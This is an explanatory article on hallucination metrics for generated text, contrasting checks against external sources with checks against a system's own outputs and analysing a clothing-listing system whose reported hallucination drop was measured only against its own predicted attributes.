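# Internal and external consistency in hallucination metrics for generated text

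## What hallucination metrics compare a text with

In research on language models, a hallucination is a claim in a generated text that contradicts or lacks support from the text's input or the facts the text is about. A claim is one checkable statement, such as "the dress is sleeveless". If a model summarizes an article about a company that missed its revenue forecast and writes that the company beat the forecast, that claim is a hallucination. An answer that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature is also a hallucination, because Jon Fosse won it. Hallucination metrics measure how often this happens in a set of generated texts, usually as the share of texts or claims that fail some check.

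The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) breaks the usual procedure into three steps. An evaluator splits the text into separate factual claims, checks each claim against outside knowledge or a known correct answer, and combines the verdicts into one score. Every metric compares claims with something, though some use only information from inside the system. The choice of what to compare claims with determines which errors a metric can detect. If a false claim agrees with that information, the metric counts it as correct, however carefully the other steps are done.

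A metric is also limited by which claims it checks. CHAIR, a common metric for image captions, checks only objects. *Measuring the Measurers* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the number of hallucinated objects divided by the number of all objects that the caption mentions. Colours are not objects, so a caption that calls a black dress white can still get a perfect score.

Evaluators often don't state what they compare a text with. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is a fictional character and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in general question answering might not, because it is true.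 Liu and colleagues want evaluators to declare three things in advance: a reference world (what counts as true), a view function (what the model could observe) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two disagree). An evaluator can then mark each claim as true, false or unknown. Liu and colleagues count only false claims as hallucinations, so their definition is narrower than the one above, which also includes unsupported claims.

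### One dress, six comparisons

Suppose a photograph shows a black, floor-length, sleeveless dress with a deep V-neck. A system that writes shop listings first predicts a list of attributes from the photograph: colour black, no sleeves, sweetheart neckline (one shaped like the top of a heart). It then writes, "A sleeveless black gown with a sweetheart neckline," which gets the neckline wrong. An evaluator could compare this sentence with any of six things.

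| Compare the sentence with | What the evaluator has in this case | Does the wrong neckline show up? | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image itself | A photograph of a deep V-neck | Yes, if the checker can tell necklines apart | External |
| Human annotations | A person's label, "deep V-neck" | Yes, if the labels cover necklines and are right | External |
| A reference text | A person's description, "elegant evening gown with spaghetti straps" | No, because the description leaves the neckline out | External |
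| The system's predicted attributes | The entry "sweetheart" | No | Internal |
| Other samples from the same model | Five more descriptions of the photograph | Only if some of them give a different neckline | Internal |
| Other sentences of the same text | The rest of the listing | Only if another sentence gives a different neckline | Internal |

External consistency is the agreement of a text with its actual input, or with facts established outside the system. The outside source can be a photograph, a label, a human description, an encyclopedia or a product database. Internal consistency is the agreement of a text with the same system's other outputs, such as its predicted attributes, repeated answers or other sentences.

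All three internal checks are weak here because the system misread the photograph, and the same misreading can shape everything else it produces about that photograph. An internal check would work better if the system had predicted a deep V-neck and then written "sweetheart", because comparing the text with the system's own list would catch the error.

Comparing a text with a source outside the system does not guarantee a good check, though, because annotations contain mistakes. Yan and colleagues manually checked samples from several public benchmarks for image hallucination and judged between 74% and 90% of the items valid, depending on the benchmark. An item was valid if its answer was correct for the image and it tested the intended kind of hallucination.

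A more basic problem with reference texts is that two accurate descriptions of the same dress can share few words. The standard caption metrics, which *VELA* (2025) lists as BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE, score a caption by its similarity to descriptions that people wrote. A caption can lose points for a true detail that nobody else mentioned, and a single wrong word may lower its score very little. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020) gives evidence of this in news summaries, where ROUGE scores tracked human judgements of faithfulness less closely than entailment scores, which measure whether the summary follows from the article.

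"Internal consistency" has other meanings in the literature. In psychological testing, it means the agreement among the items of a single test. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) applies the phrase to a model's sampled answers, its choices of individual words and its internal activations. *A Multimodal, Multitask System for Generating E-Commerce Text Listings from Images* (Singh, 2025) uses it for the agreement between a product listing and the system's own predicted attributes. The sense defined above covers Singh's use and Liang and colleagues' use for sampled answers, but it excludes activations because they are not outputs.

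### Faithfulness, factuality and two older labels

External checks compare a text either with its input, to measure faithfulness, or with facts about the world, to measure factuality. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) make this distinction in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* and credit it to Maynez and colleagues. They also note that other researchers treat the input as the "fact", in which case the two terms mean the same thing.

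A claim can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the listing adds that the fabric is stretch crepe. Nobody can confirm that from the photograph, so the claim is not faithful in the strict sense, but it may well be true. Researchers disagree about whether to accept such additions. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept them in a summary if they were true and made the summary better, and then measured how often that was so. For each of 500 BBC articles, three trained annotators read four machine-written summaries and one by a journalist, and marked every passage that the article did not support. More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries contained hallucinations. Most of these added information that was not in the article, and over 90% of the additions were wrong. The summarizers date from 2020, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models, but they show why an evaluator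 should not accept an unsupported claim just because it might be true.

The same paper is an early source for a second division, between *intrinsic* hallucinations, which misrepresent information in the source, and *extrinsic* ones, which add information that the source does not contain. Ji and colleagues make the distinction more precise by defining intrinsic hallucinations as those that contradict the source and extrinsic ones as those that cannot be verified from it. In their example, the source says that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, so a summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary stating that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one, because the source mentions that such trials have begun but does not mention China, and so neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

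Later authors have moved these boundaries, sometimes in ways that matter for reading a metric:

- Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divide hallucinations into failures of factuality and failures of faithfulness. Under faithfulness they include self-contradiction, as when a model reduces an equation to 2x = 8 and concludes that x = 3. Their "faithfulness" therefore covers both an external check (against the input) and an internal one (within the text).
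- Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, redefine an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the model's training data. If a model repeats a falsehood that it learned in training, they count a failure of factuality and no hallucination.
- Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, keeps the older meaning of "intrinsic" but also traces intrinsic errors to logical inconsistencies within the output, which again puts an internal check and an external one under a single name.
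- *Zero-Shot Product Attribute Labeling with Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of fashion photographs, counts a prediction as a hallucination if it falls outside the list of permitted labels. "Silk" is a hallucination there if the list has no entry for silk, even for a silk dress.

Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases for definitions of the term and found no consistent use. A "hallucination rate" therefore means little unless the reader knows what the evaluator compared the text with. Under the definition adopted above, hallucinations include falsehoods learned in training and claims that neither the input nor the known facts support.

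### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory has long distinguished a metric's reliability, the degree to which it gives the same result each time, from its validity, the degree to which it measures what its users want to measure. A kitchen scale that always reads 200 grams too high is reliable, but its readings are wrong.

Yan and colleagues applied both ideas to benchmarks for image hallucination. They ran each benchmark twice on the same models, with different random seeds, and correlated the two sets of scores. They then correlated each benchmark's scores with human judgements of the same models' answers. OpenCHAIR, a variant of CHAIR with a larger vocabulary of objects, reached 0.99 on the repeat test but only 0.68 against the human judgements, so the repeat test alone would have made it look better than it was.

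Reliability also depends on what changes between the two runs. POPE asks models yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Its correlation on the repeat test was above 0.99, but it fell to 0.36 when Yan and colleagues reworded the questions so that the correct answers flipped, largely because some models tend to answer "yes" (or "no") whatever the question.

Internal consistency is mostly evidence of reliability. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) counts agreement across repeated runs of a model as evidence of reliability, and separates it from evidence that a score supports the use people make of it. A system that gives the same answer ten times is stable, but the answer may still be wrong.

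In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, grade short science answers against checklists of ten points each. Zhu built the answers so that the correct verdict on every point was known, and the model got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong. Zhu then computed KR-20, the standard statistic for internal consistency in the psychological sense, which doesn't require knowing the correct verdicts. It was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so it did not distinguish the model from a grader that makes no mistakes. In simulations with the model's error rate held fixed, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality, which means it reflected the set of answers far more than the grader.

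A metric can also be invalid because it measures the wrong thing. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study of cooperating AI agents in which a language model judged factuality. The metric was meant to count falsehoods that an agent asserted, but the judge counted any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges made the same error under the same scoring, so a better judge would not have helped.

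### Why internal checks are popular

Internal checks are appealing mainly because they are easier to run. An external check needs someone to label the inputs, or a body of trusted facts that covers the subject. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out that no suitable body of facts exists for most open-ended advice, reasoning and forecasting. Yan and colleagues ran their own validity tests on only a sample of each benchmark because human annotation takes so much effort.

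An internal check needs none of this, so a developer can run it on every output of a live system, including outputs about photographs that nobody has labelled. According to *HalluScan* (2026), checks that compare repeated answers also work with any model and require no training data. They take extra computing time, since the model has to answer each question several times. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey of detection methods, Alansari and Luqman (2025) warn that such checks are weak at detecting subtle factual errors.

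External truth is easy to obtain when software completely controls the world in which a model is tested. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) uses small grid games, chess positions and a Linux file system. The software's record of the world supplies the correct answer to most of the 1,718 test questions, without human labelling. In the grid games, GPT-5.5 gave false answers to 0.4% of the questions about what was directly in view and 25.3% of those that required it to work out the effects of an action. A developer who has only a folder of dress photographs has no such record, and the nearest available substitute is the system's own predictions.

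## A product-listing system scored against its own predictions

In October 2025 Singh, an independent researcher in Bangalore, published a system that writes a shop listing from a single photograph of a garment. He reported that one design feature cut the rate of factual hallucination from 12.7% to 7.1%. The metric compares each description with attributes the system itself predicted, so it measures internal consistency. Singh acknowledges this where he defines the metric, and he published enough detail for readers to interpret the drop.

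### From photograph to listing

Singh collected 14,214 listings of women's clothing from Myntra, an Indian shopping site, in early 2024. Each listing had a photograph, a price, the shop's description and a set of attributes. He chose 12 attributes for the system to predict. Some, such as neck style and sleeve length, are easy to see in a photograph. Fabric is harder to see, and a model can only infer the occasion a garment suits. The 12 attributes have 399 possible labels in total, including near-duplicates such as "Cotton", "Pure Cotton" and "Cotton Blend". Where the shop gave no value for an attribute, Singh entered "Unknown", and the system learned to predict that label too.

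The system writes a listing in four steps:

1. An image encoder (a Vision Transformer, which processes a picture as a grid of patches) turns the photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the whole image.
2. Two small networks, called heads, read the embedding. One predicts a label for each attribute and the other predicts the price.
3. The system writes the predicted attributes into a text prompt.
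4. A small language model, T5-Small, receives the prompt together with the image embedding and writes a title and a description. Singh calls this part the text decoder.

Singh trained all the parts together, so the attribute head and the text decoder depend on the same encoder. If the encoder doesn't clearly distinguish a deep V-neck from a sweetheart neckline, both parts are affected.

In training, the decoder's prompt named only the type of garment and the occasion, both taken from the shop's data. Singh left out the detailed attributes because he expected that the decoder would otherwise become "lazy", rephrasing the attributes and ignoring the image. When the system writes a new listing, however, the prompt contains all the predicted attributes, so the decoder can rephrase them without using the image.

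### What counts as a hallucination

Singh defines the hallucination rate as the percentage of generated descriptions that mention an attribute value contradicting what the system's own vision module predicted. The metric does not compare descriptions with the photograph or the shop's labels. Each contradictory description counts once, however many contradictions it contains.

Singh doesn't explain how he detected the contradictions. He may have searched the text for certain words, asked a language model or read the descriptions himself. With 399 labels, the choice of method could change the result considerably. A strict word search might treat "cotton" as a contradiction of "Cotton Blend", while a human reader would probably accept it. Without knowing the method, nobody can reproduce the 7.1% or tell how much of it comes from differences in vocabulary.

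Even if the predicted attributes are all correct, the metric misses some errors, such as omissions. "A lovely addition to any wardrobe" mentions no attribute, contradicts nothing and gets a perfect score. The slot error rate, an older metric for systems that turn structured data into sentences, does count omissions. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), a report on a competition between such systems, defines it as the number of missing, added, wrong and repeated values, divided by the number of attributes in the test set. Singh's metric covers only the wrong values. In the competition, missing information was the most common problem, and the systems that added less unsupported information tended to leave more out. Text with few contradictions can therefore also be less informative. Singh's full system did not write shorter descriptions than the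 version he compared it with (34 words on average, against 32), but he doesn't report how many attributes either version mentioned.

The metric also does not check claims outside the attribute list. Given a photograph of a grey hooded sweatshirt, the system described a jacket with two pockets and a zip closure. Singh marked the pockets as correct and the zip as a hallucination, but the metric checks neither claim because none of his attributes covers pockets or zips. He could find the error only by using information beyond the system's predictions.

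A third gap appears when the system predicts "Unknown". For one pink and grey saree, it predicted "Unknown" for nine attributes, including fabric. It then wrote "Pure Cotton" in the title and "Silk blend" in the description, while the shop's own text described the fabric as georgette. Neither fabric obviously contradicts "Unknown", so both could pass a check against the system's predictions even though both are wrong. Singh called the listing factually true but lacking in fluency.

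### The reported results

Singh tested his design with an ablation that removed the predicted attributes from the decoder's input but kept the image embedding. He also trained two direct image-to-text models, which write a description without predicting attributes. The table shows the better one; the other produced incoherent text, and he set it aside. The ROUGE-L scores measure overlap with the shop's descriptions.

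| Version | What the decoder receives | Hallucination rate | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Image embedding and predicted attributes | 7.0% | 0.403 |
| Ablation | Image embedding | 12.7% | 0.429 |
| Direct image-to-text model | Output of its own image encoder | Not measured | 0.419 |

Singh gives the full system's rate as 7.0% in his table of results and 7.1% in his abstract, presumably because of rounding. On the 1,422 listings in this test, the number of contradictory descriptions fell from about 180 to about 100.

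The direct model has no hallucination rate because it predicts no attributes to compare its text with. Singh scored it only by its overlap with the shop's descriptions. He set out to fix the hallucinations of direct models, but his figures don't show that his system hallucinates less than they do. Instead, he gives an example in which the direct model gave the pink and grey saree a floral print and metallic embroidery that it doesn't have. The dataset contained the shop's attribute labels for every test listing, and Singh used them to score the attribute head. He could have compared all three sets of descriptions with the same labels.

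The full system scored lower than the ablation on ROUGE-L, the only measure in the table that uses anything from outside the system. Singh suggests that the ablation was freer to invent details that happened to match the shop's wording. But the lower score could also come from wrong attributes in the prompt, or from clumsy phrasing by a decoder that had never seen such a detailed prompt in training, and ROUGE-L can't distinguish between these explanations.

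### How good were the predicted attributes?

Singh measured the attribute head against the shop's labels and reported a macro-F1 of 0.338. (An encoder trained on attributes but not prices reached 0.317.) He concedes that the score is too low for commercial use. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so 0.338 doesn't mean that about two thirds of the predictions were wrong.

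F1 is a score for one label at a time. scikit-learn's *f1_score*, a function in a software library that Singh used, computes it as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For the label "V-neck", TP is the number of V-necks correctly labelled, FP is the number of other garments wrongly labelled "V-neck", and FN is the number of V-necks given some other label. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all labels, so a label that occurs twice counts as much as one that occurs a thousand times.

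Suppose 90 of 100 dresses have round necks and 10 have V-necks, and a model answers "round" every time. Its accuracy is 90%, but its F1 is 0.95 for "round" and 0 for "V-neck", so its macro-F1 is 0.47. Now suppose the model labels one of the round necks "boat neck", a style that none of the dresses has. Accuracy drops only to 89%, but macro-F1 drops to 0.31, which is lower than Singh's figure. This happens because scikit-learn by default averages over every label that appears in either the predictions or the correct answers, so "boat neck" enters the average with a score of 0.

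The same effect occurs in real data. Yudistira, Fadhillah and Sari (2026), in *Class-Grounded Batik Captioning under Scarce Text Annotation*, tested a classifier of Indonesian batik cloth on 33 locally collected images, and it got 25 right. Its macro-F1 was 0.85 averaged over the four classes present in the images, and 0.42 when the average included four other classes that the classifier had wrongly predicted once each. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, notes that accuracy estimates the chance of a correct prediction in a given dataset, while macro-F1 mixes that with how well a model does on each class. He also found that researchers often choose macro-F1 without saying what they expect from it.

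Singh doesn't report accuracy, so the share of wrong attributes is unknown. His scores for individual attributes varied widely, with 0.830 for sleeve length but only 0.242 for neck style and 0.185 for fabric. The low scores are partly due to near-duplicate labels, since predicting "Cotton" for a "Pure Cotton" dress counts as a full mistake.

Calculating how many descriptions were false would require more than the accuracy of each predicted attribute. It would also require knowing which attributes the descriptions mention and how often the text is wrong when it departs from a prediction. The text makes a wording error when it contradicts a correct prediction, but it may be right to disagree when the head has made a prediction error, getting the attribute itself wrong. The 7.1% combines these cases and leaves out every description that repeats a wrong attribute.

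### What the comparison tests

The full system had an advantage over the ablation because its decoder was shown the same attributes that Singh used to score the text. Suppose the attribute head predicts a sweetheart neckline for the black dress with the deep V-neck. The full system has "sweetheart" in its prompt, so it writes "sweetheart" and passes. The ablation has only the image, and if it correctly writes "V-neck", the metric records a hallucination. Some of the 80 or so descriptions that account for the fall may have gone from true to false, and the metric would have counted each such change as an improvement.

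The fall therefore shows that the decoder tends to follow its prompt. Whether the text became more accurate is a separate matter.

The ablation also has a smaller flaw. During training, the decoder always received at least a short prompt, but Singh describes the ablation as receiving only the image embedding. This unfamiliar input may have caused some of the ablation's contradictions, although its higher ROUGE-L score does not suggest that the text got worse.

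Yudistira and colleagues tested a similar design with a larger language model, and they scored the captions against the true class of the cloth. When the prompt included the class that their classifier had predicted, three differently trained versions of the caption writer all named the correct class in 90.67% of 150 captions. Without the class in the prompt, two of the versions never named it correctly and the third did so in 38% of captions. Prompting with predictions can clearly help when the predictions are mostly right. But the captions also repeated the classifier's mistakes. Two cloths from Tulungagung and Lamongan became "trenggalek" in fluent descriptions, and an internal check would have passed both. (The 90.67% may be flattering, because some of the 150 images may have been in the classifier's training data.)

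Models vary widely in how readily they follow text over an image. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked ten vision-language models questions about images, adding text that pointed to a wrong answer and a warning that the text might be mistaken. In cases where a model gave one answer from the image alone and another from the text alone, Claude Sonnet followed the text about 10% of the time on everyday photographs, and LLaVA-NeXT-7B about 86%. Larger versions of LLaVA-NeXT followed the text less often. Singh's whole system has about 148 million parameters, roughly a fiftieth as many as LLaVA-NeXT-7B, so it would not be surprising if it relied strongly on the prompt.

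This need not mean that a model prefers text in general. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) separates the strength of each piece of evidence from the weight a model gives to text or images overall. In this account, a model can give more weight to images and still follow the text if the text is strong enough evidence. For example, a prompt that states the neckline outright is stronger evidence than a photograph in which the neckline is small and shadowed. If Singh's decoder behaves similarly, it will follow the prompt most closely where the image is hard to read, which is also where the attribute head is most likely to be wrong.

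The decoder did not follow its prompt completely. In one run, Singh gave attribute prediction no weight in training, so the head never learned the task. Its macro-F1 was 0.017, and the hallucination rate rose to 67.0%. Singh takes this as evidence that learning to predict attributes keeps the text factual. A simpler explanation is that the decoder could still use the image and often disagreed with nearly worthless predictions. If the head guesses "long sleeves" for a sleeveless dress and the text says "sleeveless", the metric counts a hallucination. The text did get worse in this run, with a ROUGE-L of 0.323 against 0.375 or more in the runs that trained both tasks, so the bad predictions probably did some harm, but the hallucination rate doesn't measure it.

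The same run shows that the metric can detect a head that has failed altogether, but it was much less sensitive to ordinary differences in quality. Singh reports hallucination rates for seven other settings of the training weights, with attribute macro-F1 between 0.223 and 0.302. The settings with the highest and lowest macro-F1 had the same hallucination rate, 6.7%. Across all seven, the correlation between the two figures is about 0.02, though seven runs are too few to establish that there is no relation. Singh nevertheless used the hallucination rate to choose between settings, preferring the one with the lowest rate, 5.8%. That setting also had the smallest average price error, but five of the other six predicted attributes better.

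### If the attributes were accurate

The metric would be much more informative if the predicted attributes were reliably true. A description that contradicted a prediction would then also contradict the garment, and 7.1% would be a real error rate for the listed attributes, though it still wouldn't count omissions or claims about zips. The fall from 12.7% would be a real improvement, and predicting attributes before writing would be a sensible way to achieve it. Sleeve length is the attribute Singh's system predicts most reliably, but he doesn't break the hallucination rate down by attribute.

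Newer models predict clothing attributes better, though the tests are not directly comparable. In *Zero-Shot Product Attribute Labeling with Vision-Language Models*, the best of the 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a macro-F1 of 0.640 on 18 attributes without special training. None of those attributes has more than eight labels, so the task was easier than Singh's. Fabric was the weakest category, with a score of 0.469 for the upper garment. The models also tended to give a value when an attribute did not apply, for example when no jacket was visible. In a system like Singh's, that value would go into the prompt, and a description that repeated it would pass the check.

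### The limitation in Singh's own words

Singh writes in his limitations section, "A model could be perfectly consistent with its own incorrect predictions," and adds that the metric does not guarantee external consistency. But his abstract and conclusion both present the fall as a reduction in hallucination without mentioning that the standard of comparison was the system's own output. The conclusion also suggests using the same method to write medical reports from X-rays. If such a system predicted the wrong diagnosis and repeated it in the report, the metric would not detect the error.

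Singh proposes two further evaluations. In one, a large group of annotators would compare the descriptions with the photographs and rate their factual accuracy, which would supply the missing external check. The other, which Singh calls more decisive, is a live A/B test in which a shopping site would show the generated listings to some customers and measure clicks, additions to the basket and purchases. This would show whether the listings sell clothes, but false details can also increase sales. A customer who buys a "pure cotton" saree counts as a success in all three measures, even if the saree that arrives is georgette.

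## How agreement with predictions relates to truth

Predicted attributes can be wrong, so a text may be right when it contradicts one or wrong when it repeats one. How often this happens depends partly on how many predictions are wrong, which Singh did not report. Simple arithmetic relates the internal score to the real error rate and shows when the score ranks two systems in the wrong order.

### The arithmetic of a single claim

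Take one claim about one attribute, such as the neckline of a dress, and assume that the attribute has exactly one true value. There are then three values to compare: the true one, the one the system predicted and the one in the text. Over a large set of claims, comparing them in pairs gives three rates:

- p is the rate of prediction errors, where the prediction differs from the truth.
- i is the rate at which the text disagrees with the prediction. This is the internal score.
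- e is the rate at which the text is wrong about the input.

If the dress really has a V-neck, there are five possible cases.

| Predicted | In the text | What happened | Is the text true? | Result of the internal check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-neck | V-neck | Right prediction repeated | Yes | Pass |
| V-neck | Sweetheart | Right prediction spoiled (a wording error) | No | Flag |
| Sweetheart | Sweetheart | Wrong prediction repeated | No | Pass, wrongly |
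| Sweetheart | V-neck | Wrong prediction corrected | Yes | Flag, wrongly |
| Sweetheart | Round | One wrong value swapped for another | No | Flag |

For Singh's pink and grey saree, the system wrongly predicted a geometric print and repeated the error by putting "Geometric" in the title. The shop described the print as abstract.

To find e, start with a text that copies every prediction. It is wrong exactly as often as the predictions are, so e = p. Each correction then removes one error and each spoiled prediction adds one, while swapping one wrong value for another changes nothing. Therefore

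e = p − c + s

where c is the share of all claims in which the text corrects a wrong prediction, and s is the share in which it spoils a right one. If w is the share in which the text swaps one wrong value for another, the internal score is

i = c + s + w

Corrections lower the error rate and spoiled predictions raise it, but the internal score adds them together.

Someone who knows p and i, but not how the disagreements divide, can still put limits on e. At worst, every disagreement spoils a right prediction, and e = p + i. At best, every disagreement is a correction, and e = p − i. If i is larger than p, there are too few wrong predictions for that, so at least i − p of the claims must be spoiled ones. Together these cases give

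|p − i| ≤ e ≤ p + i

(and e can't exceed 100%). This is the triangle inequality from geometry, with the rate of mismatch as the distance between two sets of values. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) also treats the disagreement between two classifiers as a kind of distance, and notes that it is easy to estimate from plenty of unlabelled examples. Unlabelled examples are not enough to estimate p and e, because both are distances from the truth.

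When i is zero, both limits equal p, so e = p. Text with a perfect internal score is therefore exactly as wrong as the predictions.

### Two systems in the wrong order

Suppose two systems each make 1,000 claims about the same garments, starting from the same predictions, 300 of which are wrong. System A copies its predictions. System B also uses the photograph when it writes, which lets it correct 120 of the wrong predictions but also makes 20 of the right ones wrong.

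| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions repeated | 700 | 680 |
| Right predictions spoiled | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong predictions repeated | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong predictions corrected | 0 | 120 |
| Internal score (i) | 0% | 14% |
| Real error rate (e) | 30% | 20% |

The internal metric ranks System A first with a perfect score, although its text contains 100 more false claims.

The metric is also misleading about individual claims in System B's text. Of the 140 claims it flags, 120 (86%) are true, compared with 680 (79%) of the 860 it passes. An editor who replaced each flagged claim with the predicted value would correct 20 claims, make 120 true claims false, and end up with System A's text.

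System C never makes a correction and spoils 140 right predictions. Its internal score is 14%, the same as System B's, but its error rate is 44%.

System B's behaviour is plausible only if the text generator uses information from the image that the attribute predictor missed. A strong vision-language model working from a weak classifier's labels might well do this. Corrections are probably rarer in a system like Singh's, where both parts depend on one encoder, though he gives no figures to test this.

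### When the ranking is right

The metric ranks systems correctly if they have equal p, make no corrections and never replace one wrong value with another. In that case e = p + i, and the system with fewer disagreements has fewer errors. A text generator that receives only the predicted attributes makes almost no corrections, because without the image it can correct a prediction only by luck.

Equal p is essential because a system that copies its predictions scores 0% whether 300 or 100 of them are wrong. The metric therefore can't distinguish System A from a system that makes a third as many errors.

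If two systems have the same share p of wrong predictions, their internal scores are guaranteed to rank them correctly when the gap between the scores is larger than 2p, whatever the mix of corrections and spoiled predictions. Singh's rates of 7.0% and 12.7% count whole descriptions. If they were rates per claim, the ranking would be certain only if fewer than about 2.9% of the predicted attributes were wrong.

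### Why a cleverer internal score has the same problem

These conditions all depend on p, which an internal metric doesn't measure. A simple argument shows that a better metric would still need p, even if it matched words more carefully or used a language model to find contradictions.

Suppose a system predicts the same attributes from photographs of two dresses, and the generated listings are also the same. One dress has a sweetheart neckline, and the other has a V-neck that the system misreads as a sweetheart. The metric calculates its score from the listing and the predictions, so both listings get the same score, although only one is true. A better judge would not help, because it would receive the same listing and predictions in both cases.

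The argument extends to any score that uses only a model's outputs. A developer could add the system's confidence, ten more descriptions or a written explanation, and this may help, since the system may be less confident about the dress it misread. But two inputs that produce all the same outputs still get the same score. For example, a cotton saree and a georgette one might look the same in a photograph, and then nothing the system produces from the photographs could distinguish them.

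Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that judge the same pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". They prove that, without labels, one cannot tell from the verdicts how often both models accept the false statement in a pair and reject the true one. If both models accept the same statement and reject the other, their recorded verdicts are the same whether they are both right or both wrong.

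Outputs alone can still prove that some errors exist. A model that accepts both statements in a contradictory pair must be wrong about one of them. Gorbett and colleagues count the pairs in which both models accept both statements, and show that this count is the best lower limit on shared errors possible without labels or further assumptions. The verdicts alone give no useful upper limit, because everything the models agree on could be false. On three of their datasets, typically 8% to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted in their text outputs were false, but contradictions proved only 2% to 11% false.

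If the text and the prediction disagree, at least one of them is wrong. An internal score of 14%, meaning that they disagree in 14% of cases, therefore proves that their error rates add up to at least 14%, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong in each case. A score of 0% doesn't prove that either is correct, because both can make the same error.

Averaging several judges' marks doesn't remove the problem either. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) treat each judge's mark as the true quality of a text plus an error. If three judges all give a text 8 out of 10, its true quality may be 8, or it may be 5 and the text may have some feature that makes all three overrate it by 3. The marks are the same in both cases, and the judges agree completely. Afrin and Shihab conclude that finding such shared errors requires an outside measure of quality or extra assumptions.

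Researchers have also looked for truth in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method that uses no labels and searches the activations for a pattern that is consistent under negation. If the pattern gives a statement a 90% probability of being true, it should give the opposite statement 10%. But a pattern with every answer reversed, which gives 10% and 90%, is equally consistent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved more generally that arbitrary features can satisfy this consistency test. In their experiments, such methods sometimes found the most prominent feature instead of the model's knowledge.

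### What makes an internal score usable

The argument above shows that an internal score can miss errors, but not how many it will miss in practice. That number depends on the system, and finding it requires some information from outside the system.

The simplest case is when p, the share of predictions that are wrong, is low and has been measured. If p is 2% and the text disagrees with 7% of the predictions, the text's real error rate is between 5% and 9%, which is narrow enough for many purposes. If p is 30%, the same 7% disagreement means the real error rate could be between 23% and 37%.

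Measuring p requires labels, and a developer who has labelled a sample could check the text against those labels directly. The internal score is therefore mainly useful for the much larger number of outputs that nobody has labelled.

Checking only the flagged claims against the photographs takes less work and still gives c and s. Since e − p = s − c, this shows whether the text is more or less accurate than the predictions. For System B, a checker would review 140 claims instead of 1,000 and find that the text has 100 fewer errors than the predictions. The same method works for comparing two versions of a system that share their predictions, provided that both texts make claims about the same attributes. Singh's full system and his ablation shared an attribute head, so checking the 280 or so flagged descriptions might have largely settled whether the fall in his hallucination rate was a real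 improvement.

A developer can also measure how strongly disagreement correlates with error on a labelled sample, then assume that the correlation holds elsewhere. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) found that 60% of wrong answers to financial questions were highly consistent. They recommend a small labelled test before anyone relies on a consistency filter in a new field. For System B, the test would show that flagged claims are wrong less often than unflagged ones (14% against 21%), so the developer would know not to use the flags as a sign of error.

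*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) compares two neural networks that differ only in the randomness of their training, and finds that they disagree on new, unlabelled examples at a rate close to their error rate. The paper proves that the two rates are equal on average if the networks are well calibrated as a group, which means, for example, that among necklines that 80% of training runs would label "V-neck", 80% are V-necks. The second network is then as likely to agree with the first as the first is to be correct.

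Calibration depends on which answers are correct, so checking it on new data requires labels. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, raise this objection to estimating error rates from disagreement between models, and add that calibration can get worse as disagreement increases. The method may therefore be least reliable on unfamiliar data, where developers most need an estimate of the error rate.

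Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) estimate a classifier's accuracy from its confidence in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, which could help a developer estimate p. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 30% of a labelled set of dresses. The method finds the confidence level that 30% of those predictions fall below. If 40% of the predictions for a new, unlabelled set fall below that level, it estimates that 40% of them are wrong. Across a range of image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

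The same paper proves that no such method can work for every kind of change in the data. Unlabelled examples show how the inputs have changed, but not whether the relation between inputs and correct labels has changed too. Garg and colleagues therefore say their own method must fail in some situations. For example, it could fail when a shop starts selling a new style of neckline, if the classifier is confidently wrong about it.

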